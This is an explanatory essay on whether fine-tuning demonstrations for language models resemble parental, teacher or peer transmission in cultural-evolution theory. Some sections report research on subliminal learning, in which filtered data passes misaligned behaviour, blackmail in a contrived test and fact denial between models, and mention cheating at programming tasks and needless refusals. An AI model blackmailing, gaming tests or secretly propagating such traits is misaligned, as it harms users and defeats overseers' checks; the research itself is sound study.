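# Vertical, oblique and horizontal cultural transmission as models for how language models learn from demonstrations

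## Three routes of cultural transmission, and what a demonstration is

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, skills and habits pass between people through learning, and how common each becomes over time. One branch sorts learning by its source. Children can learn from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults of their parents' generation, such as teachers (oblique transmission), or from others of their own generation (horizontal transmission). Researchers who use this scheme usually predict that traits learned from parents change slowly and are hard to replace, while traits that spread among peers are replaced quickly.

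Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants, also learn from people. Most of the text they learn from already existed, but people write some of it specifically for training. A company pays contractors to write good answers to given prompts, then trains the model to reproduce those answers. Each prompt and its written answer form a demonstration. The contractor could be compared to a parent, a teacher or a peer. If the prediction carried over to models, habits learned from parent-like contractors should be hard to dislodge, while the same habits learned from peer-like contractors should be easy to overwrite.

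### The theory and its history

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two geneticists at Stanford, began the mathematical theory in 1973. They wanted a formal account of how much learning could contribute to the likeness between relatives. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, a history that Feldman co-wrote, trace the work to public claims that genes determine intelligence. The first of the two 1973 models, in *Models for cultural inheritance. I. Group mean and within group variation* (Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1973), gave each learner a single parent to copy and added the influence of the surrounding group. The balance between these two influences determined how much people differed from one another. The second model included both genes and learning, and replaced the group's influence with that of randomly chosen adoptive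 parents. The theory therefore treated parents and other elders as distinct sources from the start.

Researchers who study culture took the terms "vertical" and "horizontal" from epidemiology, according to the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission*. Epidemiologists call an infection vertical when a mother passes it to her baby and horizontal when it passes between contacts. *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission* (Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, 1976) uses one model for both learning and infection, in which a person is born in one state and may convert to the other before adulthood, either by learning a skill or by catching an illness.

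In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman gave a full treatment of transmission from parent to child, from peer to peer and from teacher to student, including sections that compare parents directly with teachers. Their definition of culture, which the historical study *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* quotes, covers traits that people learn by any nongenetic process, from imprinting and conditioning to imitation and direct teaching. This definition does not require the learner to choose, admire or even see a teacher, so it does not exclude training on written answers merely because that is an odd way to learn. It is harder to say whether "parent" and "generation" mean anything for such a learner.

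Whom people learn a trait from affects whether it can spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes a case from the 1981 book in which Italian women went from having about five children on average to about two during the nineteenth century. If daughters had learned their preferred family size only from their mothers, the preference for large families would have stayed common, because mothers of five would have supplied more of the next generation's daughters than mothers of two. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that women learned the preference for small families from peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. They needed a quantitative model to find a further condition, that women had to be disposed to adopt the preference even when only a few people around them held it. If each woman had adopted the most common local preference, the preference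 for small families could not have spread against the reproductive advantage of large ones.

Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, gave the learner a more active role. Their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* developed two ideas they had been publishing on since 1978, guided variation and biased transmission. In guided variation, people learn something from others, change it by their own trial and error, and pass on the changed version. In biased transmission, people copy selectively. Tamariz, Papa and colleagues (2023), in *Context congruence*, sort these biases by what the learner responds to: the trait's appeal or usefulness, the person who displays it, or how common it is.

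The last of these includes conformist bias, which has a stricter meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. If 70 percent of a population eats with chopsticks, a newcomer who copies someone at random has a 70 percent chance of adopting them. A newcomer has conformist bias only if their chance of adopting chopsticks is more than 70 percent.

A tutorial from the Cultural Evolution Society treats research on learners' choices and research on transmission routes as separate traditions. The prediction about slow and fast change belongs to the research on routes, though the Italian case shows that a question about routes can soon lead to one about what learners are disposed to copy.

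### Parents, teachers and peers

Feldman gave everyday examples of the three routes in an interview with Kubota (2017) for Stanford's news service. Religious attitudes and political preferences are typical of what people learn from their parents (vertical transmission). They may pick up preferences in books, entertainment, food or clothing from peers (horizontal transmission). They also learn from older people other than their parents (oblique transmission), and Feldman's example was teachers.

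Published work uses these labels less consistently than this, and the classification of teachers varies most. Tamariz and colleagues define transmission between successive generations as vertical when it is between biological relatives and oblique when it is between non-relatives. They note that many studies call both "vertical", and they do the same, so learning from an expert counts as vertical in their experiment. Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002), in *Semes and Genes in Africa*, instead list oblique transmission as a kind of horizontal transmission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "oblique" to transmission from peers as well as from authority figures.

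This inconsistency matters because someone who decided that contractors resemble teachers, and then looked up what the theory predicts for teachers, could find slow change in one paper and fast change in another. Answering the question about contractors requires the three-way division, which separates teachers from both parents and peers.

Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, divide the categories more finely. They separate an aunt from an unrelated adult and a sibling from an unrelated playmate, and they put grandparents in their own category, together with strong oral traditions that elders have left behind. They make these distinctions because an aunt probably knows much the same things as a mother, so learning from her may conserve a culture almost as well, while new traits are more likely to come from outside the family. On this view,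 the teacher's category matters less than how much the teacher's repertoire overlaps with what the learner would have acquired at home.

The number of people transmitting and receiving a trait also matters. In one-to-many transmission, many learners copy a single person, as when a class adopts its teacher's pronunciation or fans adopt a celebrity's opinions. In many-to-one transmission, also called concerted transmission, many people press the same trait on one learner. Hewlett and colleagues give adolescent initiation ceremonies as the classic case. They also give an everyday example from hunter-gatherer camps, where everyone nearby makes sounds of disgust when a child refuses to share food.

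Hewlett and colleagues call many-to-one, or concerted, transmission and conformist bias almost opposites, although in both a learner ends up doing what the group does. A conformist learner notices what is common and decides to copy it; among the Aka, foragers of the Central African Republic, 41 percent of adults said they had learned particular songs or dances by watching and listening to many others. In concerted transmission, the group decides what the learner must acquire. A model in training is closer to the concerted case, at least in who decides, because the company picks the demonstrations and the model cannot look elsewhere.

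Oblique transmission can change a culture quickly or slowly, depending on how many teachers each learner has and whether they agree. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, follow Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in treating one-to-many and many-to-one transmission as two forms of the oblique route. In one-to-many transmission, a single influential figure can change a culture rapidly, since the next figure may teach something else. Many-to-one transmission, where a like-minded community influences each young person, tends to produce uniformity and lasting traditions.

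### What a demonstration does to a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The company trains the model on text, often trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights so that each actual next token becomes more probable. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, arguments and many styles of writing. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

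The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the company trains the base model further on demonstrations so that it answers questions the way the contractors did. The set of demonstrations is tiny compared with the pretraining text. Contractors do not have to write all of it, because a company can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation.

After that, most companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rates them. The scoring system may be a second model trained on people's judgements, or an automatic check such as whether a computer program runs. Training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People still influence the outcome through the ratings, but nobody writes an answer for the model to reproduce. The comparison with a parent or teacher demonstrating a task therefore applies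 most directly to fine-tuning.

The quantity that fine-tuning reduces, its loss, is short enough to write down:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | prompt, answer so far)

The loss is a sum with one term for each token of the contractor's written answer. Each term measures how improbable that token is under the model, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. The term is zero if the token has probability 1 and grows large as the probability approaches zero.

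In an example demonstration, the prompt is "Who will win the next election?" and the contractor's answer is "Nobody knows yet." Suppose the answer splits into four tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities below before training and after some training steps. The figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token in the answer | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
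|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| knows | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| yet | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.004 | 5.52 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

Adding the losses is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The model's probability of producing this exact answer rose from 0.4% to 18%.

More than half of the original loss came from the first word, because a base model could continue from that question in many other ways, such as with a candidate's name, a poll or another question. The training step is uneven in the same way. The model computes a raw score for each possible token, then converts these scores into probabilities. The loss pushes up the raw score of the contractor's token with a strength of 1 minus its current probability, which is 0.95 for "Nobody" and only 0.20 for the full stop. It pushes down every other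 token's score in proportion to that token's probability. A demonstration therefore changes the model most where the contractor departs from what the model would have written, and hardly at all where they agree. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the change also affects its answers to questions that no contractor answered. This is how a few thousand demonstrations can instil a habit as general as admitting uncertainty.

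The formula includes the prompt and the answer but not who wrote the answer. If two contractors submit the same sentence for the same prompt, each submission has the same effect on the model. In Boyd and Richerson's theory, by contrast, a person may copy a prestigious neighbour and ignore a dull one. The writer's standing can affect fine-tuning only through the company's earlier decisions about whom to hire and which answers to keep, or through traces the writer leaves in the wording.

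### Slow to change, in one learner or in a population

Sources differ in how strongly they state the prediction. Feldman told Kubota that learning from parents would be "very conservative in terms of rates of change". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states without qualification that horizontal transmission produces faster cultural change than vertical, and credits the 1981 book. Fieldworkers have also adopted the prediction as a working assumption. *Distribution and Transmission of Medicinal Plant Knowledge in the Andean Highlands*, for example, describes vertical transmission as highly conservative, with slow cultural evolution. A table in the 2002 African study is more careful. It lists the rate of change as slow under vertical transmission, but under horizontal transmission only as something that "can be rapid". People usually state the prediction without the "can", and so omit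 the conditions for rapid change, which depend largely on how many people each learner can copy.

"Slow to change" and "resists replacement" can also refer to either retention, which is how well a single learner keeps a trait through later learning, or persistence, which is how long a trait stays common in a population as its members are replaced. Some of the evidence on language models concerns retention and some concerns persistence. A man who cooks his mother's soup every winter for sixty years but teaches the recipe to nobody has perfect retention, but the recipe is lost when he dies. Playground rhymes persist even though most children drop them within a few years, because the next class has already learned them.

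Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's models describe how traits persist, by following the share of a population that has a trait from one generation to the next. *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission* (Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues, 1982) compared pathways by their different effects on the "evolutionary stability" of traits. Tamariz and colleagues, in the experiment with experts and peers, are also referring to persistence when they write that horizontal transmission can guarantee the conservation of information for only one biological generation.

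Yet it is easy to confuse influence that lasts across generations with influence that lasts throughout a person's life. In their 2026 survey of students and their families, Tamariz and colleagues describe parents as a "stabiliser" that preserves beliefs across generations, and a few lines later they say that parental influence lasts throughout a person's life. Both may be true of people, but the second does not follow from the first, because a family tradition survives as long as each parent passes it on while the children are young, even if the children's beliefs change later in life.

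For language models, retention and persistence are entirely separate. Retention is whether a single model keeps a habit through further training. For example, a company fine-tunes a model to admit uncertainty, then trains it on something else, and one can test whether it still admits uncertainty. Persistence is how long a habit stays common across successive models. Companies replace a model after a year or two, so the habit stays common only if the successors acquire it through fresh demonstrations, distillation or pretraining text that older models helped to write. The theory made a prediction only about persistence. An experiment that removes a habit from one model with a little extra training is evidence about retention, and doesn't show how long the habit will last among models in general.

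### Four readings

Literature searches turned up no paper that maps the three routes onto demonstration data. The positions below are therefore interpretations based on the theory's definitions and the closest published work, and no school of researchers advocates any of them.

On the parental reading, demonstrations resemble what a child learns at home. They reach the model early in its life as an assistant, from the people creating it, and it has no one else to turn to. A second reading treats contractors as teachers, because they are adults hired by somebody else to instruct a learner that is not theirs, and they follow written guidelines. Anyone who adopts this reading has to decide whether a large workforce with one rulebook counts as many teachers or one. On the peer reading, the contractors are many ordinary people, contemporaries of the model's users, who write as one person answering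 another. Their contributions come and go with each new batch of data, much as fashions do. On the last reading, the three routes describe a kind of learner that a language model is not, because a trained model has no parents, belongs to no generation, and is shaped by a loss that does not take account of who is speaking.

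## The case that demonstrations resemble parental transmission

A child learns how to talk, eat and greet people from whoever is raising it, before it can compare them with anyone else. On the parental reading, a base model is in a similar position when training on demonstrations begins. It can already write, but it has not been trained to act as an assistant by answering the question, admitting doubt and turning some requests down. The developer chose the people who wrote the examples and the rules they followed, and the model cannot seek out other examples for comparison. It also cannot ignore an example the way children often do, because training pushes the weights towards every answer in the set.

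Fine-tuning on demonstrations also seems to determine much of how the finished model behaves. For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual demonstrations, then compared them with the production models without training them further. The two versions scored almost alike on tests that included unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks, so later stages such as reinforcement learning had apparently changed these behaviors little. The team warns that other companies' models may differ. It also credits pretraining and fine-tuning together, which leaves open how much the demonstrations did alone.

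Contractors don't fit the role of parent neatly, though. In the first of the 1973 models, each learner had a single parent, whereas a fine-tuning set may have hundreds of contributors, none of whom made the language model. One way around this is to treat the company as the parent and the contractors as speaking for it, since the company made the language model and controls who talks to it.

### The earlier model as parent

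Companies often train a new model on answers written by an earlier model instead of a contractor. This makes the comparison with parents more literal, because the new model learns from a predecessor of its own kind. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats such models as generations in the population-genetic sense and likens training on a single predecessor's output to asexual reproduction. In support, he says that most of the data leading developers use after pretraining is synthetic (written by models), "over 98% in documented cases".

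NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated over 98 percent of the data used in supervised fine-tuning and a later stage. The figure covers both stages combined, so it does not describe demonstrations alone. NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated items after pretraining. Half went into supervised fine-tuning. The other half were people's judgements of answers, which trained a scoring model and were also used in the later stage.

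According to the report, NVIDIA fine-tuned first on about 800,000 coding examples and then on 200,000 general ones, so the 10,000 human items are about 1 percent of the demonstrations. If they all went into the general stage, they made up 5 percent of it. People also wrote many of the questions, because NVIDIA drew some prompts from logs of real conversations. NVIDIA was presenting the model as a tool for generating synthetic data, so its own share of such data was probably high for 2024. Gilestro also cites Microsoft's Phi-4 report, but two reports from 2024 are weak evidence for a claim about leading developers in general.

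A comparable count for 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, and the companies with the strongest closed models publish little about who writes their demonstrations. The available descriptions suggest that people write few of them. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out long research tasks, calls expert demonstrations labour-intensive, costly and difficult to scale. Developers instead have a stronger model write them, or fine-tune a model repeatedly on its own output. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set drawn mainly from NVIDIA's published Nemotron datasets, with other collected data and more synthetic data added. A well-funded company with a closed model may still buy many expert answers, but outsiders can't tell what fraction of its demonstrations they make up.

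Nemotron-4 belongs to a line of descent among NVIDIA's models, but other companies' models contributed to every generation. Its first teacher was Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. NVIDIA trained an unfinished version of its base model on conversations that Mixtral had generated, and the result outperformed Mixtral. That model then generated the conversations for the next version. The following year, as *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes, Nemotron-4 generated mathematical text for a successor's pretraining, and also question-and-answer data, alongside models from Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The newsletter Turing Post judges that most distillation in 2026 takes place within one company, whose new models learn from its earlier ones.

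### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Parents also pass on habits they never set out to teach. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a similar effect in language models and named it subliminal learning. They released the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and a typical answer begins 654, 823, 571. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, which are demonstrations in the ordinary sense. The student has no instruction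 about owls. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

A student model trained on data from an owl-loving teacher names the owl over 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent without that data, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

Cloud and colleagues also found that preferences passed through computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems, as Brodsky recounts in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to misbehave, had it write mathematical reasoning, and filtered out anything suspect. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. The effect also occurs outside language. A small network learned to recognise handwritten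 digits from a teacher's numerical outputs, in some cases without seeing any images of digits.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern with about 26,000 examples. A student with all its weights trained named the cat, its teacher's favourite, 3 percent of the time, while a student with the smallest possible add-on named it 87 percent of the time. With 500,000 examples, however, full training also passed on the preference strongly, so LoRA makes the effect easier to get but is not its cause.

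Nief and colleagues' other finding is harder to dismiss. One student named the wolf in 50 percent of answers when its opening instructions matched those it had seen in training. When the instructions were left blank, the rate was 13 percent, close to its starting rate of 9 percent. If a preference shows only under familiar instructions, it has been inherited more weakly than it appears from the headline numbers. The traits are also very simple, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge in Nature Asia's summary of the paper, and it is unclear how often more complex ones would pass similarly.

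### Why shared weights act like kinship

The most important result for the parental reading is that number lists from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must come from the same base model for this to happen.

A toy model with three weights shows why. Suppose its number output is the sum of the first two weights, and its preference for owls equals the first weight. Increasing the teacher's preference for owls by 0.1 raises the first weight by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. The student trains only to match that number output. Both of the first two weights affect the output equally, so training raises each by 0.05, and the student's preference for owls also rises by 0.05. A student whose preference for owls depends on the third weight instead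 would match the numbers just as well, but its preference for owls would not change. In a real network, the effect of any one weight depends on the values of all the others, so two models with different starting weights differ in the same way as these two students.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let *d* be the teacher's small shift away from the shared starting weights, and let *J* be the matrix recording how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately *Jd*. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

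*s* = *c* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *c* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is

*d* · *s* = *c* |*Jd*|²

which cannot be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix in place of *J*ᵀ, so the square no longer appears and the guarantee is gone. The argument covers a single small step on the teacher's complete outputs. Actual students take many steps on sampled text, so it explains the tendency without predicting anything like 60 percent.

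Subliminal learning resembles kinship because the data carry a signal that only a learner built the same way can pick up. Human cultural transmission does not require this similarity. An adopted child learns its parents' language as well as a biological child would, and the theory has included adoptive parents since 1973. In this respect, subliminal learning is closer to genetic inheritance than to what Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman meant by vertical transmission.

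The parental analogy is also slightly off for the standard experiment, where teacher and student are copies of one model and the student does not descend from the teacher. They are more like twins, whom the three-way scheme would count as peers. NVIDIA's pipeline is closer to parent and child, since an earlier stage of a model taught a later stage of the same model. A successor pretrained from new random weights does not have this relationship to the earlier model, even if it keeps the family name.

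### Strangers can pass traits on too

Later work has made the rule about shared weights less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a set of small open models that let them vary the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They measured how often a student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, and how much that probability rose in those cases.

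| What teacher and student share | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Unrelated models influenced each other more often than chance would predict, but usually by very little. Sharing random starting weights increased the influence, although mostly in pairs that also had identical pretraining. The effect between unrelated models may vanish at larger sizes. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen on number lists from OLMo, an open American model, and OLMo on lists from Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, OLMo named the dog in 11.9 percent of answers before training on lists from a Qwen model that favored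 dogs, and in 13.2 percent afterward.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than just the tokens it chose. Teacher-student pairs from the same model then had no consistent advantage. Kinship therefore seems to matter when a student learns from demonstrations, which are finished answers, and much less when it learns from the teacher's full probabilities.

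Ordinary prose can also transmit a model's habits. For *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training set and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the answers. Although the two models have different starting weights, the student picked up two of the teacher's peculiar habits, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The student showed neither habit when other companies' models wrote the answers. Removing the prompts where an answer mentioned a date hardly reduced the confusion about dates, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's eliminated it.

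That teacher and student came from one company, but Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found transfer between companies. He fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a small base model from Meta, on answers by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to 20,000 prompts, after removing the four answers that a filter flagged as politically sensitive in China. The student still denied about 35 percent of the documented facts in a test on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre, up from about 1 percent. A list of numbers doesn't pass traits to an unrelated model, but an essay can carry faint traces of its writer's outlook, and Feng and colleagues report that later studies found such traces in supposedly clean text. A teacher model can therefore influence students unrelated to it, so kinship is a poor test of which models count as parents.

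### The base model is no newborn

None of this supports treating a human contractor as a parent. A contractor's sentences don't come from a set of weights, so they cannot carry the kind of signal that passes between copies of a model. A contractor's unstated habits reach the model only through wording and meaning, as any stranger's would.

By the time fine-tuning on a contractor's demonstrations starts, the base model has already been trained on text by millions of people, including customer-service scripts and a great deal of advice. If early influence is what makes someone a parent, those writers have a better claim to be the model's parents than the contractor does.

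A defender of the parental reading can reply that assistant behaviour is still new to the model. A model pretrained on many helpful answers can imitate one, but it can imitate a troll or an exam paper just as readily. The demonstrations make the helpful answer its normal response. This reply has some force, because fine-tuning changes a model most where a demonstration differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

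This reply was stronger a few years ago, when base models had seen little text laid out as an assistant's answers. In 2024, NVIDIA was already adding a small number of question-and-answer examples to the last trillion tokens of Nemotron-4's pretraining. Developers now do this on a much larger scale. NVIDIA has since published a synthetic pretraining collection in the style of fine-tuning data, which *EngGPT2* (2026) says was generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. For the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the mathematical part of that collection alone supplied about 4 percent of the training tokens. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further, turning pretraining documents themselves into instructions and answers. Probably as a result of such practices, the supposedly untaught base version of Qwen3.5 is much more likely than other base models to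 identify itself as Qwen, as Conmy noticed.

Where pretraining data includes demonstrations of assistant behaviour, the first ones come from other models, often another company's, and contractors later correct and refine the behaviour. Even where contractors do introduce a new behaviour, that doesn't make them parents. Most people, for example, first learn to drive as near-adults, from an instructor whom somebody else may have chosen and paid for. The comparison to parents fits paid contractors worst, although it was meant to describe them, and it best fits a pipeline like NVIDIA's second round, where an earlier stage of a model wrote most of the demonstrations for a later one.

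## The case that demonstrations resemble teaching by non-parents

Of the three routes, oblique transmission best describes how paid contractors teach a model through demonstrations. Their position is much like that of a driving instructor, who did not raise the pupil, works for a school and follows a syllabus that somebody else wrote. A company hires the contractors to show the model how an assistant should answer, and gives them written rules for doing it. They have no tie to the model before the job begins and usually none after it ends.

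The definition can also include the company that buys the demonstrations. Trommsdorff (2008), in *Intergenerational Relations and Cultural Transmission*, describes the oblique route as working through "socialization institutions and other agents", such as the friends of a learner's parents. A school is such an institution because it decides who teaches, what they teach and whom they teach. The company makes the same decisions. Trommsdorff adds that transmission can be more or less planned, and demonstrations are near the planned end.

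### OpenAI's forty contractors

The best-documented workforce of this kind dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with it.

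OpenAI's researchers hired candidates largely for judging answers as the researchers themselves did. In a screening test, candidates flagged passages likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several model answers by quality, and the researchers measured how often these judgements matched their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to delicate prompts out of 7, and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75 percent agreement and a writing score of 6, though the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

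The contractors went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. All 19 who answered a later survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

The resulting training set had 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and customers had submitted the rest to earlier versions of the model. The contractors' count overstates how much they wrote, because they often supplied one general instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers recombined into multiple training items. The answers were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

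OpenAI trained the model for 16 passes over this small set, which is closer to drill than to most classroom teaching. The model got worse at predicting answers outside the training set after the first pass, but people preferred the results of the longer training.

### One teacher or forty

A workforce with one rulebook could count as many teachers or as one, depending on how much the individual contractors differ. When OpenAI's contractors compared answers, they agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Choosing at random between two answers would produce agreement about half the time, so the contractors still disagreed a good deal. Researchers on an earlier text-summarisation project agreed at about the same rate, 73 percent.

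Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same vendors. These people did not take the screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3 percent of the time.

In a further test, the researchers divided the original contractors into five groups, trained a scoring model on the choices of four groups and had it predict the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for people whose choices it had been trained on. Learning the particular tastes of the people it was predicting therefore improved the model's accuracy by about three percentage points.

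These results suggest that OpenAI could have replaced its contractors without changing InstructGPT much. But they all concern rankings, and InstructGPT beat GPT-3 so easily that very different judges might have agreed on the winner. A direct test, which Ouyang and colleagues do not report, would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model on demonstrations from two workforces with the same rulebook, then compare the copies.

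The instructions contractors receive can matter more than which contractors are hired. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers also told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and InstructGPT became prone to hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction was partly responsible, although it would have influenced the model more through the contractors' rankings than through their demonstrations.

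Whether the model learns from one teacher or many therefore depends on the trait. When the guidelines settle a matter, such as whether to admit uncertainty, the forty contractors are in effect assistants to one teacher. The model learns from forty people on matters the guidelines leave to the writer, which might include the choice of an example or the tone of a joke. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the contractors' preferences and also to their own, because they wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases.

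This makes the theory's mathematics hard to apply. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's models use the share of teachers who have a trait to calculate the share of pupils who will acquire it. But a contractor can demonstrate a trait without having it. Someone who never hedges in conversation can write a carefully hedged answer for pay. For any trait that the guidelines fix, a survey of the contractors' own habits would do little to predict what the model will learn.

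### Recruiting experts in 2025 and 2026

Companies now look for more specialised teachers. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers, sometimes at hundreds of dollars an hour. OpenAI has reportedly used Juilliard students to teach a model to compose music and former investment bankers to teach junior banking work, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025).

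Applicants to Mercor submit a form, then an AI system interviews them about their area of expertise and staff review the result. Fortune (2026) found advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and reported in January that Mercor was paying out about $2 million a day. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

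Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for The Verge, as Longreads recounts. A Chinese version of the feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), opens with a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost content marketing work to AI. After her interview with Mercor's system, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts that a chatbot user might send. For each prompt, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

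Katya's ideal answers fit the definition of a demonstration, and she wrote them as an appointed outsider under close direction, so the comparison with teachers still holds. But she knew less about the model and the client than most teachers know about their pupils and schools. OpenAI's contractors in 2022 could ask the researchers what they wanted, whereas Katya's managers didn't tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and referred only to "the client".

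The checklists are a larger change. Models have become good at programming partly through trial and error, because a computer can run a program to check whether it works. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have, according to 凤凰网, spent billions of dollars having professionals write down what good work in their field looks like. A developer can use such a list to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Fortune describes Mercor's contractors grading a model's legal briefs and financial memos against detailed rubrics, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares the work to editing.

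A contractor who writes checklists acts as an examiner, and examiners influence pupils without showing them how to do anything. The comparison with teachers fits the ideal answers that Katya wrote, but it only loosely fits the checklists, which developers may increasingly want from experts.

### Many to one, then one to many

Many contractors write demonstrations for one dataset, which is used to train one model, and that model then answers a very large number of people. The contractors' teaching is many-to-one transmission, while the model's influence on its users is one-to-many transmission to the extent that they adopt what they read. Only the many-to-one stage concerns how a model learns from demonstrations.

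Hewlett and colleagues compare many-to-one, or concerted, transmission with two other ways a group can shape a learner, conformist bias and cumulative transmission. In cumulative transmission, which is their own proposal, a learner builds up a skill through repeated and varied interactions with many people. An Aka child, for example, learns net hunting by trying to trap chickens in nets lying around camp, joining hunts and listening to stories about hunters' mistakes.

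| | Conformist bias | Concerted transmission | Cumulative transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls what the learner acquires | The learner | The group | Varies |
| Differences within a culture | Small | Small | Small |
| Differences between cultures | Large | Large | Large |
| Cultural change | Intermediate, can be rapid | Slow | Slow |
| Acceptance of new traits | Can be easy | Difficult | Difficult |
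| Harmful traits | Possible | Possible | Less likely |
| Examples | Dress, dance | Social norms, religion | Cooking, language, gender roles |

The group's control over what the learner acquires and the expectation that the learner will comply carry over most clearly to fine-tuning. Cumulative transmission is a poor match because it depends on a learner who keeps coming back out of curiosity and tries things out.

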